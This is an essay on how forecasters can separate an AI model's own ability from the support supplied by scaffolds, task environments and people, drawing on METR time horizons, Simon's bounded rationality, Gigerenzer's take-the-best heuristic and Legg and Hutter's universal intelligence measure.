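# Separating AI Capability from Environmental Support in Capability Forecasts

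## Models, scaffolds and task environments

A household dishwasher gets plates about as clean as a person at the sink does, with almost none of the person's skills. It cannot even pick up a plate. Someone loads the racks, adds detergent and shuts the door, and the machine sprays hot water around a sealed box until the food comes off. *What the Near Future of Artificial Intelligence Could Be* (Floridi, 2019) attributes this success to the box, which fits the machine's simple capacities. Washing dishes at a sink is far harder for a machine, because a robot has to grasp and skilfully handle slippery objects of different kinds. Robots were not ready to do that commercially in 2019, according to IEEE Spectrum's *Dishcraft Robotics Takes Over Dishwashing From Humans*. Loading a dishwasher is also hard for robots, and around the same time the Toyota Research Institute was using that task to study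 whether they could work reliably in an ordinary home.

An artificial intelligence (AI) system succeeds at a task partly because of what it can do and partly because of what surrounds it, and success alone does not show how much each contributed. Someone who saw only a dishwasher's clean plates, for example, might wrongly expect it to be able to clear the table soon. According to Floridi, the more capable the machine, the less its surroundings need arranging. A rising success rate can therefore come from better machines or from better-arranged surroundings, and a forecaster who wants to know how AI will do somewhere new has to tell these apart.

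The *model* is the trained network itself, before anyone adds software, tools or people. A language model on its own takes in text and produces text. To make it act, developers wrap it in a *scaffold*, often called a harness, which is software that gives the model tools, memory, prompts and a loop in which to act. *Agentic Large Language Models* (van Duijn, van der Meer and colleagues, 2026) defines an agent as a large language model plus a harness. That harness builds the prompts, processes the answers, calls outside tools and tracks progress without a person steering each step. Usage of the two terms is unsettled, and Hugging Face's *Harness, Scaffold, and the AI Agent Terms Worth Getting Right* (2026) grew out of a question about what they mean. Here they mean the same thing. An "evaluation harness" is the separate infrastructure that hands out test tasks and grades the results. Anthropic's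 *Demystifying evals for AI agents* makes this distinction and adds that evaluating an agent means evaluating the model and its harness together.

The *task environment* is everything a system acts on and gets information from while doing a task, including the instructions, the feedback and the physical setting. For a coding agent, this includes the files, the error messages and the wording of the request. *Environmental support* is any feature outside the model that makes success easier, including the scaffold and helpful features of the task environment. *Apparent competence* is the success people observe under one particular set of supports. *General ability* is what a system can do across a wide range of environments, including ones nobody prepared for it. For example, a dishwasher has high apparent competence when someone has installed and loaded it, but it has almost no general ability.

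Cognitive scientists have long made a similar distinction between competence and performance. *Anthropocentric bias in language model evaluation* (Millière and Rathkopf, 2024) defines performance as how closely a system's behaviour matches some standard of success, and competence as its computational capacity to meet that standard under ideal conditions. Apparent competence is a kind of performance. General ability is close to competence in this sense, but it concerns many ordinary conditions rather than ideal ones. Its definition also leaves open which environments count and how much weight each should get, so general ability may not have a single correct value.

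*Elicitation* means finding prompts, tools and settings that reveal what a model can do. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) uses methods that include adding a scaffold and having several copies of a model criticise one another's answers. A *verifier* is a test, program or proof checker that automatically determines whether an answer is right. For code, the verifier is usually a set of unit tests, which are small programs that run the code and check what it does.

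### Four places where support can sit

An AI system can get support from software, the structure of its task, its physical setting or people. As an example of software support, van Duijn and colleagues report that explicit reasoning and verification steps turned failed coordination between language models into reasonable play in the cooperative card game Hanabi. Task structure helps in SWE-bench Verified, a set of real problems from open-source Python projects, because its makers kept only well-specified problems whose solutions a program can check. Amazon changed the physical setting by designing whole warehouses to suit its robotic shelves. Axios' *A robotic dish-scrubber for commercial kitchens* (2019) describes how restaurant workers help a robot from the startup Dishcraft by sorting plates and bowls into separate slots of a cart and wheeling it into the machine before the robot's magnetic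 arm picks anything up.

The boundaries are rough. Unit tests are part of the task's structure, but an agent can learn from them during the task only if its scaffold lets it run them. A clear instruction is also task structure, but a person had to write it. One kind of support can also replace another. Dishcraft's workers do sorting that a better vision system and robotic hand might do, and a company could move that work from people to software without changing how many dishes come out clean.

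### From a score to a forecast

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a fixed scoring rule. Testers run an agent on each task, often several times because results vary between runs, and a grader marks each attempt. The score is usually the share of tasks the agent passes.

Even a simple success rate depends on what the tester allows. Anthropic gives the example of an agent that succeeds in 75% of attempts at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that three attempts all succeed is 0.75³, or about 42%, and the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.25³, or about 98%. With a verifier to discard the failures, a user can get a correct result from three attempts close to 98% of the time. The same agent has only about a 42% chance of satisfying a customer who needs all three results to be right and has nobody checking them.

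To forecast capabilities, an analyst scores successive models, plots the scores against release dates, fits a line and extends it. The analyst then treats some future score, often without saying so, as a sign that AI will be able to do some job outside the benchmark. This inference holds only if the job provides much the same supports as the benchmark did, or if the agent no longer needs them.

Percentage scores also cannot register much more progress once models near a benchmark's ceiling. Anthropic notes that language models went from 40% to over 80% on SWE-bench Verified in one year. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, uses a measure that has no ceiling in principle, called the *time horizon*. This is the length of task, measured by how long it takes human experts, at which an AI agent is predicted to succeed at a stated rate, usually 50%.

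Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, computed it from 170 tasks in software and machine learning research, which ranged from one second to 30 hours of human work. They paid skilled people to do most of the tasks and took the geometric mean of the successful times as each task's length. They ran each agent about eight times per task and counted every run as a success or a failure. Then they fitted a logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that relates the chance of success to the logarithm of the human time:

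$$p = \sigma\big(\beta\,(\log h - \log t)\big), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-x}}$$

Here *p* is the predicted chance that the agent completes the task, and *t* is the time the task takes a human. The values of *h* and *β* are fitted separately for each agent. When *t* equals *h*, the two logarithms cancel, and σ(0) is one half, so *h* is the task time at which the predicted chance of success is 50%. *β* sets how steeply that chance falls as tasks get longer. Because the formula uses logarithms of time, going from one minute to two lowers the bracketed term by as much as going from four hours to eight.

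With natural logarithms and *β* = 1, the formula simplifies to *p* = *h*/(*h* + *t*). Kwa and colleagues estimated the horizon of o3, an OpenAI model, at about 110 minutes. An agent with that horizon and *β* = 1 would have a 50% chance of completing a 110-minute task, an 80% chance of completing one of about 28 minutes and a 20% chance of completing one of a little over seven hours. Real agents are fairly close to this, as the 80% horizons in the study were four to six times shorter than the 50% horizons, compared with exactly four times for *β* = 1.

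A 50% horizon of two hours refers to tasks that take people two hours, not to how long the agent can work alone. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The 50% is an average across tasks, so the agent's success rate on a particular two-hour task may be much higher or lower. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* reports that GPT-5, whose horizon is about two hours and 17 minutes, always succeeded on around a third of tasks of 90 minutes to three hours, always failed on around another third and had mixed results on the rest.

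Support affects both the agent's results and the human times that METR compares them with. METR runs each model in a scaffold that it chose after trials on a small set of practice tasks, and it caps the number of tokens (the word fragments a model reads and writes) the agent may use. Its tasks are self-contained, with success criteria that a program can check. The people METR timed knew the field but not the particular project. When Kwa and colleagues took a handful of problems from their own organisation's code, outside contractors needed 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. An agent's horizon could therefore be hours when measured against contractors' times but minutes when measured against maintainers' times.

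Like any score, a time horizon becomes a forecast when forecasters extrapolate its trend. Kwa and colleagues fitted a straight line to the logarithm of the horizon against release date and found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2025. Extending the line, they projected that the horizon would reach one working month between mid-2028 and mid-2031. Since May 2026, METR has warned that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks.

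### Two opposite errors

People can credit a model with something its surroundings supplied. Millière and Rathkopf give the human example of a student who passes a test by cheating, but the same error can occur without cheating. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), automated testing in controlled lab environments often overestimates how useful AI systems are in practice. One study it cites found that an agent could write working code that still needed considerable human work on documentation, formatting and quality before it could be used in a real project. A grader that checks only whether the code works would give it full marks, and a forecaster who concluded from those marks that the agent could do a programmer's job would overlook the human work still needed.

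A test can also miss an ability because the environment lacks something the model needs. A student who can't solve a problem in their head may solve it with pen and paper. Millière and Rathkopf describe an experiment in which people beat language models at matching verbs to their subjects in deeply nested sentences. The people had received instructions, practice and feedback, and the models had received none. When Lampinen put a few worked examples in the prompt, the models did as well as the people or better. Agents can also run out of budget. AISI gave recent models much larger compute budgets across several fields and found that fixed-budget tests can systematically underestimate them, especially the newer ones. The same problem affects time horizons, which were longer in AISI's cybersecurity tests when it raised the token limit.

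The same result can look like either error, because a tool that lets a model succeed may have uncovered an ability or done the work itself. Language models do well at letter puzzles of the form "ABC is to ABE as MNO is to what?", but Lewis and Mitchell found that they did worse when the puzzle used a scrambled alphabet. They concluded that the models lacked a general capacity for analogy. Webb and colleagues replied that the scrambled version requires counting letter positions, which the models did badly without a tool such as a Python interpreter. If a model succeeds once it has the interpreter, Millière and Rathkopf would ask whether the missing piece is conceptually separate from the ability under test. Counting is separate from analogy, so on their view the interpreter removes an obstacle. In a test of counting, the same interpreter would supply the answer.

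To handle such cases, METR (2024) proposed in its elicitation guidelines that evaluators sort failures into three groups. Spurious failures have an easy fix that would work on nearly any task, as when a bug in the scaffold cuts off the end of the instructions. The evaluator should repair these or count the run as a success. Real failures have no obvious fix, as when the model reasons wrongly about a difficult technical idea. These still count as failures if an honest effort to fix them on practice tasks has not worked. Tradeoffs have a fix that helps on one kind of task and may hurt on another. METR acknowledges that calling a real failure spurious makes the capability estimate too high, and that overlooking an easy repair makes it too low. It also described the scheme as informed guesswork that it had not yet tested.

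Millière and Rathkopf complain that researchers doubt a language model's successes but take its failures at face value, probably from a reasonable wish not to anthropomorphize it. This caution guards only against overestimating the model. It does not make a forecast safe, because a single score can contain errors in both directions. A benchmark with tidy instructions and automatic grading may overstate how well an agent would do in an office job, while a tight token limit holds the same agent below what a determined user could get from it. Discounting every score by a fixed amount would correct the first error but make the second worse.

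### What different kinds of evidence can show

Theory can clarify whether there is a definite line between a system and its surroundings, but it cannot determine how much each contributes. The cleanest evidence for that comes from experiments that hold the model fixed and change the software around it. For example, in *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev ran two models in three harnesses on the same 50 tasks. This design shows the harness's effect for those models and tasks.

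Kwa and colleagues scored many of their tasks for messiness on 16 features, such as whether the setting changes while the agent works, and compared success rates on tidy and messy tasks after allowing for task length. They did not assign messiness at random, so messy tasks may also be harder in ways that the 16 features do not capture.

Evidence from real work is closest to what most forecasts are about. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) reports consistent gaps between agents' apparent abilities on benchmarks and what they do reliably in practice, and *Benchmarked Yet Not Measured* (2026) examines 28 documented deployments in education, healthcare and software engineering. Such cases show that benchmark scores can be a poor guide to usefulness. They are weaker evidence of how often this happens, and weaker still of why, because a hospital differs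 from a benchmark in many ways at once. Unlike the other evidence, the record for robots and driverless cars covers many years in which operators chose the setting, prepared it and later widened it. But the operators were also improving their machines over those years, which makes it hard to separate the effects of the machines from those of the setting.

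## What bounded and ecological rationality say about agents and their surroundings

Economists in the early 1950s usually assumed that a decision-maker knew the options, had a stable ranking of their outcomes and could work out which option was best. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who also helped to found AI research, doubted that any real person or animal could do this. In *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, Simon (1955) set out to replace this "economic man" with a decision-maker who has only the information and computing power that organisms actually have. Researchers call this approach *bounded rationality*.

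A bounded chooser can *satisfice*, which means looking through options one at a time and taking the first that is good enough. In one of Simon's examples, a person selling a house cannot compare every future offer, so they settle on an acceptable price, which Simon calls an aspiration level, and take the first offer that reaches it. If no offer does, the seller can lower the price or look for buyers elsewhere. *Modeling Managerial Search Behavior based on Simon's Concept of Satisficing* (2021) turns the idea into an algorithm and quotes Simon's view that more persistent organisms rely more on widening the search and less on lowering their standards.

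How well a satisficer does depends on the options it comes across. A seller who knows little about house prices may still do well in a town full of eager buyers. Hertwig, Leuker and colleagues (2021), in *Studies in Ecological Rationality*, trace the environmental half of the theory to a 1956 paper in which Simon argued that features of the environment let an organism choose in simpler ways. He later compared rational behaviour to a pair of scissors, with the structure of the task as one blade and the computing capacity of whoever performs it as the other. Explaining the behaviour requires studying both.

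### The ant on the beach

Simon's best-known illustration is an ant walking home across a beach, from *The Psychology of Thinking*, a chapter of *The Sciences of the Artificial* (first published in 1969). The ant veers to ease its climb up a small dune, goes around a pebble and stops to meet another ant. Its path is irregular and hard to describe, and someone who saw only a drawing of it might take it for the track of an expert skier. Simon explains that the ant knows roughly where home is but cannot see far, so it deals with each obstacle as it gets there. The complexity of the path comes mostly from the beach. Another small creature with a home in the same place might take much the same route, and so might a machine with a few rules such as "climb steep slopes at an angle".

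The ant example shows only that complex behaviour need not come from a complex agent, not that it never does. An animal that had memorised the whole beach and planned its route in advance could leave a similar track, and we could not tell the two animals apart from one track on one beach.

Simon accepted something close to this. He called the ant's simplicity an empirical hypothesis, which researchers would test by checking whether a few simple properties explain its behaviour on this beach and similar ones. Other beaches would help because the two animals would sometimes behave differently on them. Simon notes that an ant is easy to trap in a long detour because it does not think about obstacles further on. A planner with a map would avoid the detour.

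In *Models of Environment*, Miłkowski (2016) gives a related reply to people who take Simon's ant to mean that the surroundings alone explain behaviour. On his reading, Simon's models always include the agent's inner architecture too. This architecture helps to explain behaviour across environments because it stays the same from one to another.

Simon then made the same claim about people, having forecast in 1965 that machines would be able to do any work a man can do within twenty years. He limited the claim about people to thinking, leaving out "glands and viscera", and counted a person's memory as part of the environment. Counting memory this way weakens the claim considerably. A doctor's knowledge of thousands of diseases becomes part of the doctor's surroundings, and it is much easier to call what remains simple.

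This accounting would treat most of what a language model learned in training as part of its environment. A forecaster has good reason to treat that knowledge as part of the model instead, because the model brings it to every new job but leaves behind the files, tests and colleagues from its last one.

### Sight, storage and food

Simon's 1956 paper, *Rational Choice and the Structure of the Environment*, describes an imaginary organism in a case simple enough to calculate. The organism needs only food, can store a limited amount of energy, and spends its time exploring, eating and resting. It lives in a maze of branching paths, with food at a few of the branch points, and starves if it goes too long between meals.

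Two of the model's four quantities describe the environment: *p* is the share of branch points that have food, and *d* is the number of paths leading on from each point. The other two describe the organism, which can see *v* moves ahead and store enough energy for *H* moves between meals.

From any point the organism can see *d* points one move away, *d*² points two moves away, and so on up to *d*ᵛ points at the limit of its sight. Each move it makes brings another *d*ᵛ points into view. Once it sees food it may need *v* moves to get there, so it has *H* − *v* moves in which to search, and in that time it inspects (*H* − *v*)*d*ᵛ new points. It starves if every one of them is empty. If food is scattered at random, and if there was none in sight at the start, the chance of this is

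$$Q = (1-p)^{(H-v)\,d^{v}}$$

and the chance of surviving to the next meal is 1 − *Q*.

In Simon's example, one point in 10,000 has food, ten paths lead from each point, and the organism can see three moves ahead and has 100 moves to find food. Each move reveals 1,000 new points, with about a 9.5% chance that at least one has food. Over 100 moves the organism inspects 100,000 points, and its chance of starving is about 1 in 22,000. An organism that could not see ahead would inspect only 100 points and would starve about 99% of the time.

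Changing one quantity at a time, and leaving the others at Simon's values, gives these results:

| Change | New points inspected | Chance of starving before the next meal |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100,000 | about 1 in 22,000 |
| 50 search moves instead of 100 | 50,000 | about 1 in 150 |
| Half as much food | 100,000 | about 1 in 150 |
| Sight of two moves instead of three | 10,000 | 37% |
| Five paths from each point instead of ten | 12,500 | 29% |
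| One path from each point | 100 | 99% |

Halving the food harms an organism as much as halving its search time, so doubling its storage could make up for halving the food. The value of sight, however, depends on the layout. In a maze with ten paths at every point, seeing one move further multiplies the view by ten. With only one path, each step reveals one new point however far the organism can see. A sighted organism starves there as often as a blind one, so someone who studied it only in that maze would wrongly conclude that its sight was useless.

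The opposite mistake is just as easy to make. Suppose that one point in ten has food. A blind organism with 100 moves would then starve in only about one in 38,000 searches, slightly less often than the sighted organism in Simon's much poorer world, so anyone comparing survival rates alone would rank the blind organism first.

The formula also assumes that paths never meet, but on a square grid they do. An organism that sees three moves ahead and walks in a straight line there brings only seven new points into view at each step. At Simon's food density, it would find a meal within 100 moves about 7% of the time. An organism that wandered would do worse, because it would keep looking at places it had already seen. *Simon's satisficing forager model on a lattice*, a loose computer version of the model, also shows that vision and fairly direct movement matter when food is rare.

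Simon retold the model as a short story, which he reprints in his autobiography, *Models of My Life*. Its hero, Hugo, lives alone in a castle of almost endless rooms, a few of which have a table laid with food. He can see five or six rooms ahead through the glass doors, and he spends about three hours a day looking for meals. One day he finds rye bread on the table, thinks of white French bread and walks on. His searches take longer from then on, although the castle has not changed. Hugo's new taste has lowered *p* in the formula, because fewer tables now hold food he will accept. So how supportive an environment is depends partly on what the agent wants from it.

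The model shows that the same success rate can come from very different mixtures of ability and environmental support, and that improving one can raise the success rate a lot or not at all, depending on the other. Its results are not measurements of a real animal. It assumes that food does not run out, that nothing competes for it, and that the organism always recognizes it.

### Take-the-best

Simon's organism gets by with a simple method. The psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, the cognitive scientist Peter Todd and their colleagues later asked when simple methods do as well as complicated ones, or better. They call a heuristic, or rule of thumb, *ecologically rational* to the degree that it fits the structure of the environment where someone uses it.

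Their standard example is a rule called take-the-best, for deciding which of two things scores higher on some measure. Suppose the question is which of two German cities has more people. The available cues are yes-or-no facts, such as whether a city has a university or a team in the top football league. Gigerenzer (2019), in *Axiomatic rationality and ecological rationality*, gives the rule in three steps:

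1. Look at the cues in order of validity, starting with the highest.
2. Stop at the first cue on which the two cities differ.
3. Choose the city that has a "yes" on that cue.

A cue's validity is the share of correct answers it gives among the pairs it separates. If the football cue separates 100 pairs of cities and points to the larger city in 80 of them, its validity is 0.8. Once a cue separates a pair, the remaining cues are ignored.

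It seems that throwing away so much information should cost accuracy. Whether it does depends on how the cues' weights compare. The usual alternative is a weighted sum, which gives each cue a number of points and picks the city with the higher total. Take-the-best makes the same choices as a weighted sum with the same cue order if each weight is larger than all the later weights put together:

$$w_i > \sum_{j=i+1}^{n} w_j \qquad \text{for } i = 1, \dots, n-1$$

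Weights of 8, 4, 2 and 1 pass this test, since 8 is more than 4 + 2 + 1, 4 is more than 2 + 1, and 2 is more than 1. A city that wins on the first cue therefore has the higher total, whatever its values on the other three. Weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1 fail because a city with only the first cue gets 4 points, while a rival with only the other three gets 6. Take-the-best picks the first city, but the weighted sum picks the second.

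Even then, the two methods rarely disagree. Four yes-or-no cues allow 16 profiles, which form 120 pairs. With weights of 4, 3, 2 and 1, the weighted sum contradicts take-the-best in three pairs, ties in five and agrees in the other 112.

Take-the-best and a weighted sum often agree, partly because other conditions also lead them to the same choice. If one city is at least as good on every cue and better on one, any weighted sum with positive weights will choose it, and so will take-the-best. A weaker condition, cumulative dominance, compares running totals of the cues. If earlier cues never weigh less than later ones, a city with the first and second cues cumulatively dominates one with the first and third. Gigerenzer reports that Şimşek looked for these three conditions in 51 real data sets, from fields such as medicine, business and ecology. In half of the data sets, at least 90% of the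 comparisons met one or more of them.

Take-the-best can also predict better than the weighted sum. In *How Good Are Simple Heuristics?* (1999), Czerlinski, Gigerenzer and Goldstein compared it on 20 data sets with multiple regression, which estimates the best weights from the data. On average, take-the-best looked up 2.4 cues and regression used 7.7. On the data they had learned from, regression was right 77% of the time and take-the-best 75%. In cross-validation, where each method learned from half of the data and predicted the other half, take-the-best was right 71% of the time and regression 68%.

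Gigerenzer explains the reversal by splitting prediction error into parts:

$$\text{prediction error} = \text{bias}^2 + \text{variance} + \text{noise}$$

Bias is how far a method's average prediction is from the truth. Variance is how much its predictions change when it learns from a different sample. Regression has to estimate seven or eight weights, so with a small sample it partly fits chance patterns. Take-the-best estimates only the order of the cues. If the environment meets one of the three conditions, take-the-best has no more bias than a weighted sum with the same cue order, and its lower variance can make it more accurate. Variance shrinks as samples grow, so Gigerenzer accepts that complex models may predict better with very large amounts of data.

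The three-point lead is modest, and it is little evidence of how the methods would compare if the environment changed. Both halves of each data set came from the same source, so the test measured how well a method handled new cases from the same environment. A rule that wins because one cue outweighs the rest could start losing once that cue no longer did.

The same research shows how surroundings can hide ability. Many people, including doctors, are bad at working out what a positive medical test means when the question is given in conditional probabilities, but they do much better with counts. Suppose 10 in every 1,000 people have a disease, and a test detects 8 of them but also gives a positive result for 99 of the 990 healthy people. It is then fairly easy to see that only 8 of the 107 people who test positive, or about 7%, have the disease. Gigerenzer reports substantial improvements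 among undergraduates and doctors when counts are used. They learned no medicine from the change in format, so an examiner who used only conditional probabilities would have underestimated them.

The philosopher Kim Sterelny doubted that such findings extend to environments that contain opponents. Simple rules may help someone catch a ball, he argued, but "catching a liar is another" problem, because liars adjust to whoever is trying to catch them. Hertwig and colleagues reply that unpredictable opponents can be a reason to prefer simple rules. The Nash equilibrium, the textbook solution in game theory, is best only if the other player also follows it, and real players often do not. A simpler player can assume that the opponent acts at random and take the action with the highest average payoff. This reply is fair for games that two people play once, with a list of possible moves, but it does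 not really address Sterelny's liar, who can invent a new move.

### Where cues come from

Take-the-best starts with a list of cues that somebody had to write. Felin and Koenderink (2022) argue in *A Generative View of Rationality and Growing Awareness* that starting from a given list skips much of the difficulty. In the best-known computer simulation of the city task, the programs received 83 German cities and nine yes-or-no facts about each. A city has countless other features, and picking out nine that bear on population already takes some understanding of cities.

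Felin and Koenderink think real environments "teem" with possible cues and that the important ones may be small, quiet or hidden. Someone looking for lost keys passes over much larger objects because they have an image of keys in mind. At a noisy party, people can follow one conversation even when others are louder. What stands out depends on what the person is looking for, so counting and weighing features of the room would not reveal it in advance. They also complain that the city task involves little real uncertainty, since anyone can look up the answer.

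They do not reject ecological rationality altogether. They accept that its methods can work where the relevant cues are given, and want to identify their limits. Defenders can fairly add that take-the-best is a theory of how people use cues, and that a theory of how people find cues would not make it wrong. Hertwig and colleagues treat part of the gap as an open research question, namely whether people can learn the structure of an environment incidentally, without being taught. But people have to notice a cue before they can learn how reliable it is; Simon's Hugo, for example, walked past the bread for years before he learned anything he wanted to know from it.

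The criticism seems right about the city task, and it applies to AI benchmarks too. In SWE-bench Verified, an agent gets a problem description that contains roughly what it needs. In an office, the deciding fact may be in an old email that nobody has mentioned. Doing well on the benchmark shows that an agent can use good cues, but it doesn't show whether the agent can find them, which one with search tools might do very well. Testers could find out by giving agents the same problem with and without the helpful description.

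### The stable-world principle

Gigerenzer draws a general lesson about AI from this work in the Behavioral Scientist interview *Staying Smart in a Smart World*. He says that algorithms excel in stable situations, including well-defined games such as chess and Go, and calls this the *stable-world principle*. He expects much less from them where the future may not resemble the past, especially where human behaviour is involved.

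The split between bias and variance shows why this might be so. A flexible method needs many examples to keep its variance down, and old examples help only if the world still works the same way. A stable environment can still be very large. Chess allows about 10¹²⁰ different games, far too many for any computer to check, but computers benefit from its rules staying the same.

Gigerenzer also expects people to make the world more stable to suit machines. He told Fractal, an AI company, that the future of driving is probably cars that need no human help but work only in restricted areas. He said we would need a stable environment and more predictable people to benefit from these cars, and that humans might eventually lose the right to drive. Floridi calls a similar process "enveloping".

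By the end of 2026 the principle had a mixed record. Some of AI's greatest successes were in areas where the principle predicts success. AI had proved mathematical conjectures that had been open for generations, and the rules of proof do not change. AI agents could also complete self-contained software tasks that take skilled people many hours. But computers can also check proofs and programs easily, which helps in both training and using a model. These successes therefore cannot show whether stability or easy checking was responsible.

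Language is harder to fit in. A conversation has no fixed list of moves, and people bring language models documents and problems that did not exist when the models were trained, yet the models are still useful. performativebafflement, in *Human relevances last gasp*, a critical blog post, points out that Gigerenzer's book on the subject came out in 2022, before GPT-4, and ignored the generative models that already existed. That complaint about timing is fair, but the post's other claim, that people who ask a chatbot about careers and marriage will end up better off than people who do not, is a guess.

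Gigerenzer could answer that language is fairly stable, since grammar and vocabulary change slowly. El Podcast's notes on an interview with him list translation next to chess as a task where AI works. But this answer risks letting any task count as stable once AI has mastered it, and then the principle would be useless for forecasting. It needs a measure of stability that forecasters can apply before they see how AI performs.

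The prediction about driving has come partly true. Driverless taxis work in restricted areas, but they share the streets there with pedestrians and human drivers, and no city has banned either to make room for them. Their operators have relied more on choosing suitable places than on making people's behavior predictable.

A narrower version of the principle fits this record better: change does the most harm when it makes a system's knowledge outdated and the system has no way to notice. A model that has to answer from memory needs the project to be the same as it was last year, but an agent that can read the current files, run the program and see the error message does not. The scaffold can therefore provide part of the stability that Gigerenzer requires of the world, and a forecaster would need to know how quickly a workplace changes and how much of that change the agent will be able to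 see.

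## Whether ability can be defined apart from an environment

The survival rate of Simon's organism depended on its maze as well as its eyesight, so a high rate did not show that it could see well. Testers might avoid this problem if they could average an agent's results over every possible environment, since no single environment could then inflate or lower its score. *Universal Intelligence* (Legg and Hutter, 2007) turned this idea into a formula, and it is probably the most serious attempt to measure ability without first choosing an environment.

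### Universal intelligence

Legg and Hutter start from an informal definition of intelligence as an agent's "ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments". In their model, the agent and the environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a numerical reward, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, two coins are tossed each round, and the agent wins a dollar if it guesses how many will land heads. If the coins are fair, the best strategy is to guess one every time, but if they are biased, the agent has to notice this and change its guess.

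Their measure of an agent's intelligence is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V_{\mu}^{\pi}$$

Here *π* is the agent, treated as a rule for choosing the next action based on everything that has happened so far. *μ* is one environment, and *E* is the set of all environments that a computer program could describe and whose rewards total at most 1. *V* is the agent's expected total reward in that environment. *K*(*μ*) is the environment's Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it.

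The formula adds up the agent's expected reward in every computable environment, giving simpler environments more weight. Each extra bit in an environment's program halves its weight, so an environment that needs ten more bits than another counts for about a thousandth as much.

There are infinitely many environments, so they cannot all have the same weight. Legg and Hutter favour the simple ones because of Occam's razor, the rule of preferring the simplest explanation that fits the evidence. Someone who sees 2, 4, 6, 8 expects 10 next, although a longer formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58. Agents that, on average, expect 10 score higher under Legg and Hutter's weights.

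Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, would score very low. It earns a high reward at chess, but chess is only one environment, with a small weight, and Deep Blue can do nothing in the others. A crude program that keeps a table of which actions have earned rewards would rank above it. AIXI, a theoretical agent that no computer can run, gets the top score. Legg and Hutter were unsure how people would score, since their brains are largely specialised for human senses, and wondered whether some learning algorithms might score nearly as high.

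Nobody can calculate these scores exactly, because no program can compute *K* for every environment. Legg and Hutter accept this, since they were offering a definition and left practical tests for later. The formula also takes the agent's boundary as given, which is a problem for separating a model from its supports. A language model on its own and the same model in a coding scaffold are different agents with different scores, so somebody has to decide which one to measure before the averaging starts.

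### No free lunch

Counting every problem equally, instead of giving simple environments more weight, would make all methods perform the same on average. David Wolpert and others proved this in the 1990s in the no-free-lunch theorems.

A row of four lamps shows why. Each lamp is on or off, so there are 16 possible patterns. A learner sees three lamps and guesses the fourth. Two patterns fit whatever it saw, one with the last lamp on and one with it off. If all 16 patterns are equally likely, any guess is right half the time, so a learner that sees three lit lamps and expects the fourth to be on does no better than one that expects it to be off. Adding lamps to the row would not help, because the lamps the learner had seen would still be no evidence about the others.

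*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorems to cross-validation, which chooses the method that best predicts held-back data. Averaged over all problems, choosing the method that predicts those data worst works equally well. No sensible scientist would choose that way, so Wolpert infers that scientists rely on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to express mathematically.

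The theorems do not show that methods perform equally well on real problems. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) point out that almost all the data sets in an equal-weight average are noise, while real data have patterns that a short program can capture. They rearranged tables of data on airline delays and advertising clicks as pictures and gave them to networks designed for images. The networks still learned patterns that carried over to new cases. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that one flexible learner that favors simple patterns can do well across a wide range of real problems.

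Igel and Toussaint's *Recent Results on No-Free-Lunch Theorems for Optimization* gives the exact condition under which methods that search for the best option tie on average across a set of equally likely problems. Shuffling the values in any problem in the set must always produce another problem in the set. This condition is so demanding that a set of realistic landscape maps fails it, because randomly shuffling the heights destroys the hills.

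Legg and Hutter can therefore correctly reply that the theorems don't apply to their measure, because it doesn't weight environments equally, but they still have to justify the weights. Wolpert treats a preference for short programs as another assumption about which problems will occur. *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the breadth of Legg and Hutter's measure but rejects their appeal to Occam's razor. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) argues that a learning method can be justified relative to some assumptions but not absolutely.

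Wolpert's formula calculates a method's expected performance by multiplying how well it does on each problem by how likely that problem is, then adding up the results. The performance figures describe only the method and the probabilities only the world, so we can describe them separately, but we need both to calculate an overall score.

### The choice of reference machine

The length of a program depends on the language it is written in, so Legg and Hutter have to choose a *reference machine*, an idealised computer that runs the programs whose lengths they count. They are partly reassured by a standard result that any such machine can imitate any other using a translation program, so switching machines adds at most the translator's length to *K*.

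This is less reassuring for the weights, because *K* is in the exponent. A 100-bit translator adds little to the length of a million-bit program, but it can change an environment's weight by a factor of 2¹⁰⁰, or about 10³⁰.

*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) shows that such changes can reverse the ranking. Suppose that AIXI's first action, under the original weights, is to go left. Suppose also that in one environment, going left first means no reward ever again, while any other first action brings the highest reward forever. There is a reference machine on which this environment's program is so short that the environment carries 99.9% of the weight. On that machine, AIXI scores at most 0.001, while an agent that goes right scores at least 0.999.

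Every other environment's weight falls by a factor of 1,000, which is the same as adding about ten bits to its program. This change is small, yet the order still reverses. With a similar construction, Leike and Hutter show that for any computable agent, even one that does nothing, there is a machine that gives it a score very close to the top.

These machines are contrived, and Leike and Hutter call them unnatural. Legg and Hutter had acknowledged in 2007 that rankings could change with the machine, but they expected little effect on very capable agents as long as the machine was simple. The later result does not refute that expectation, but it means someone has to specify which machines are natural, and nobody has found a good way to do so. One could require a short translator to some approved machine, but then the choice of approved machine determines which machines count as natural. Once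 the machine is fixed, each agent has a definite score relative to that machine.

One agent can be ranked above another without weighting environments if it does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. Leike and Hutter prove that this never happens across all computable environments. Whenever a rival would do better in some environment, they can construct another that rewards the first agent for a choice the rival would not make, and punishes the rival. It can easily happen across a smaller set of environments. If one coding agent outperforms another in all twenty workplaces that a forecaster cares about, the forecaster does not need to weight them.

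### Chollet's alternative

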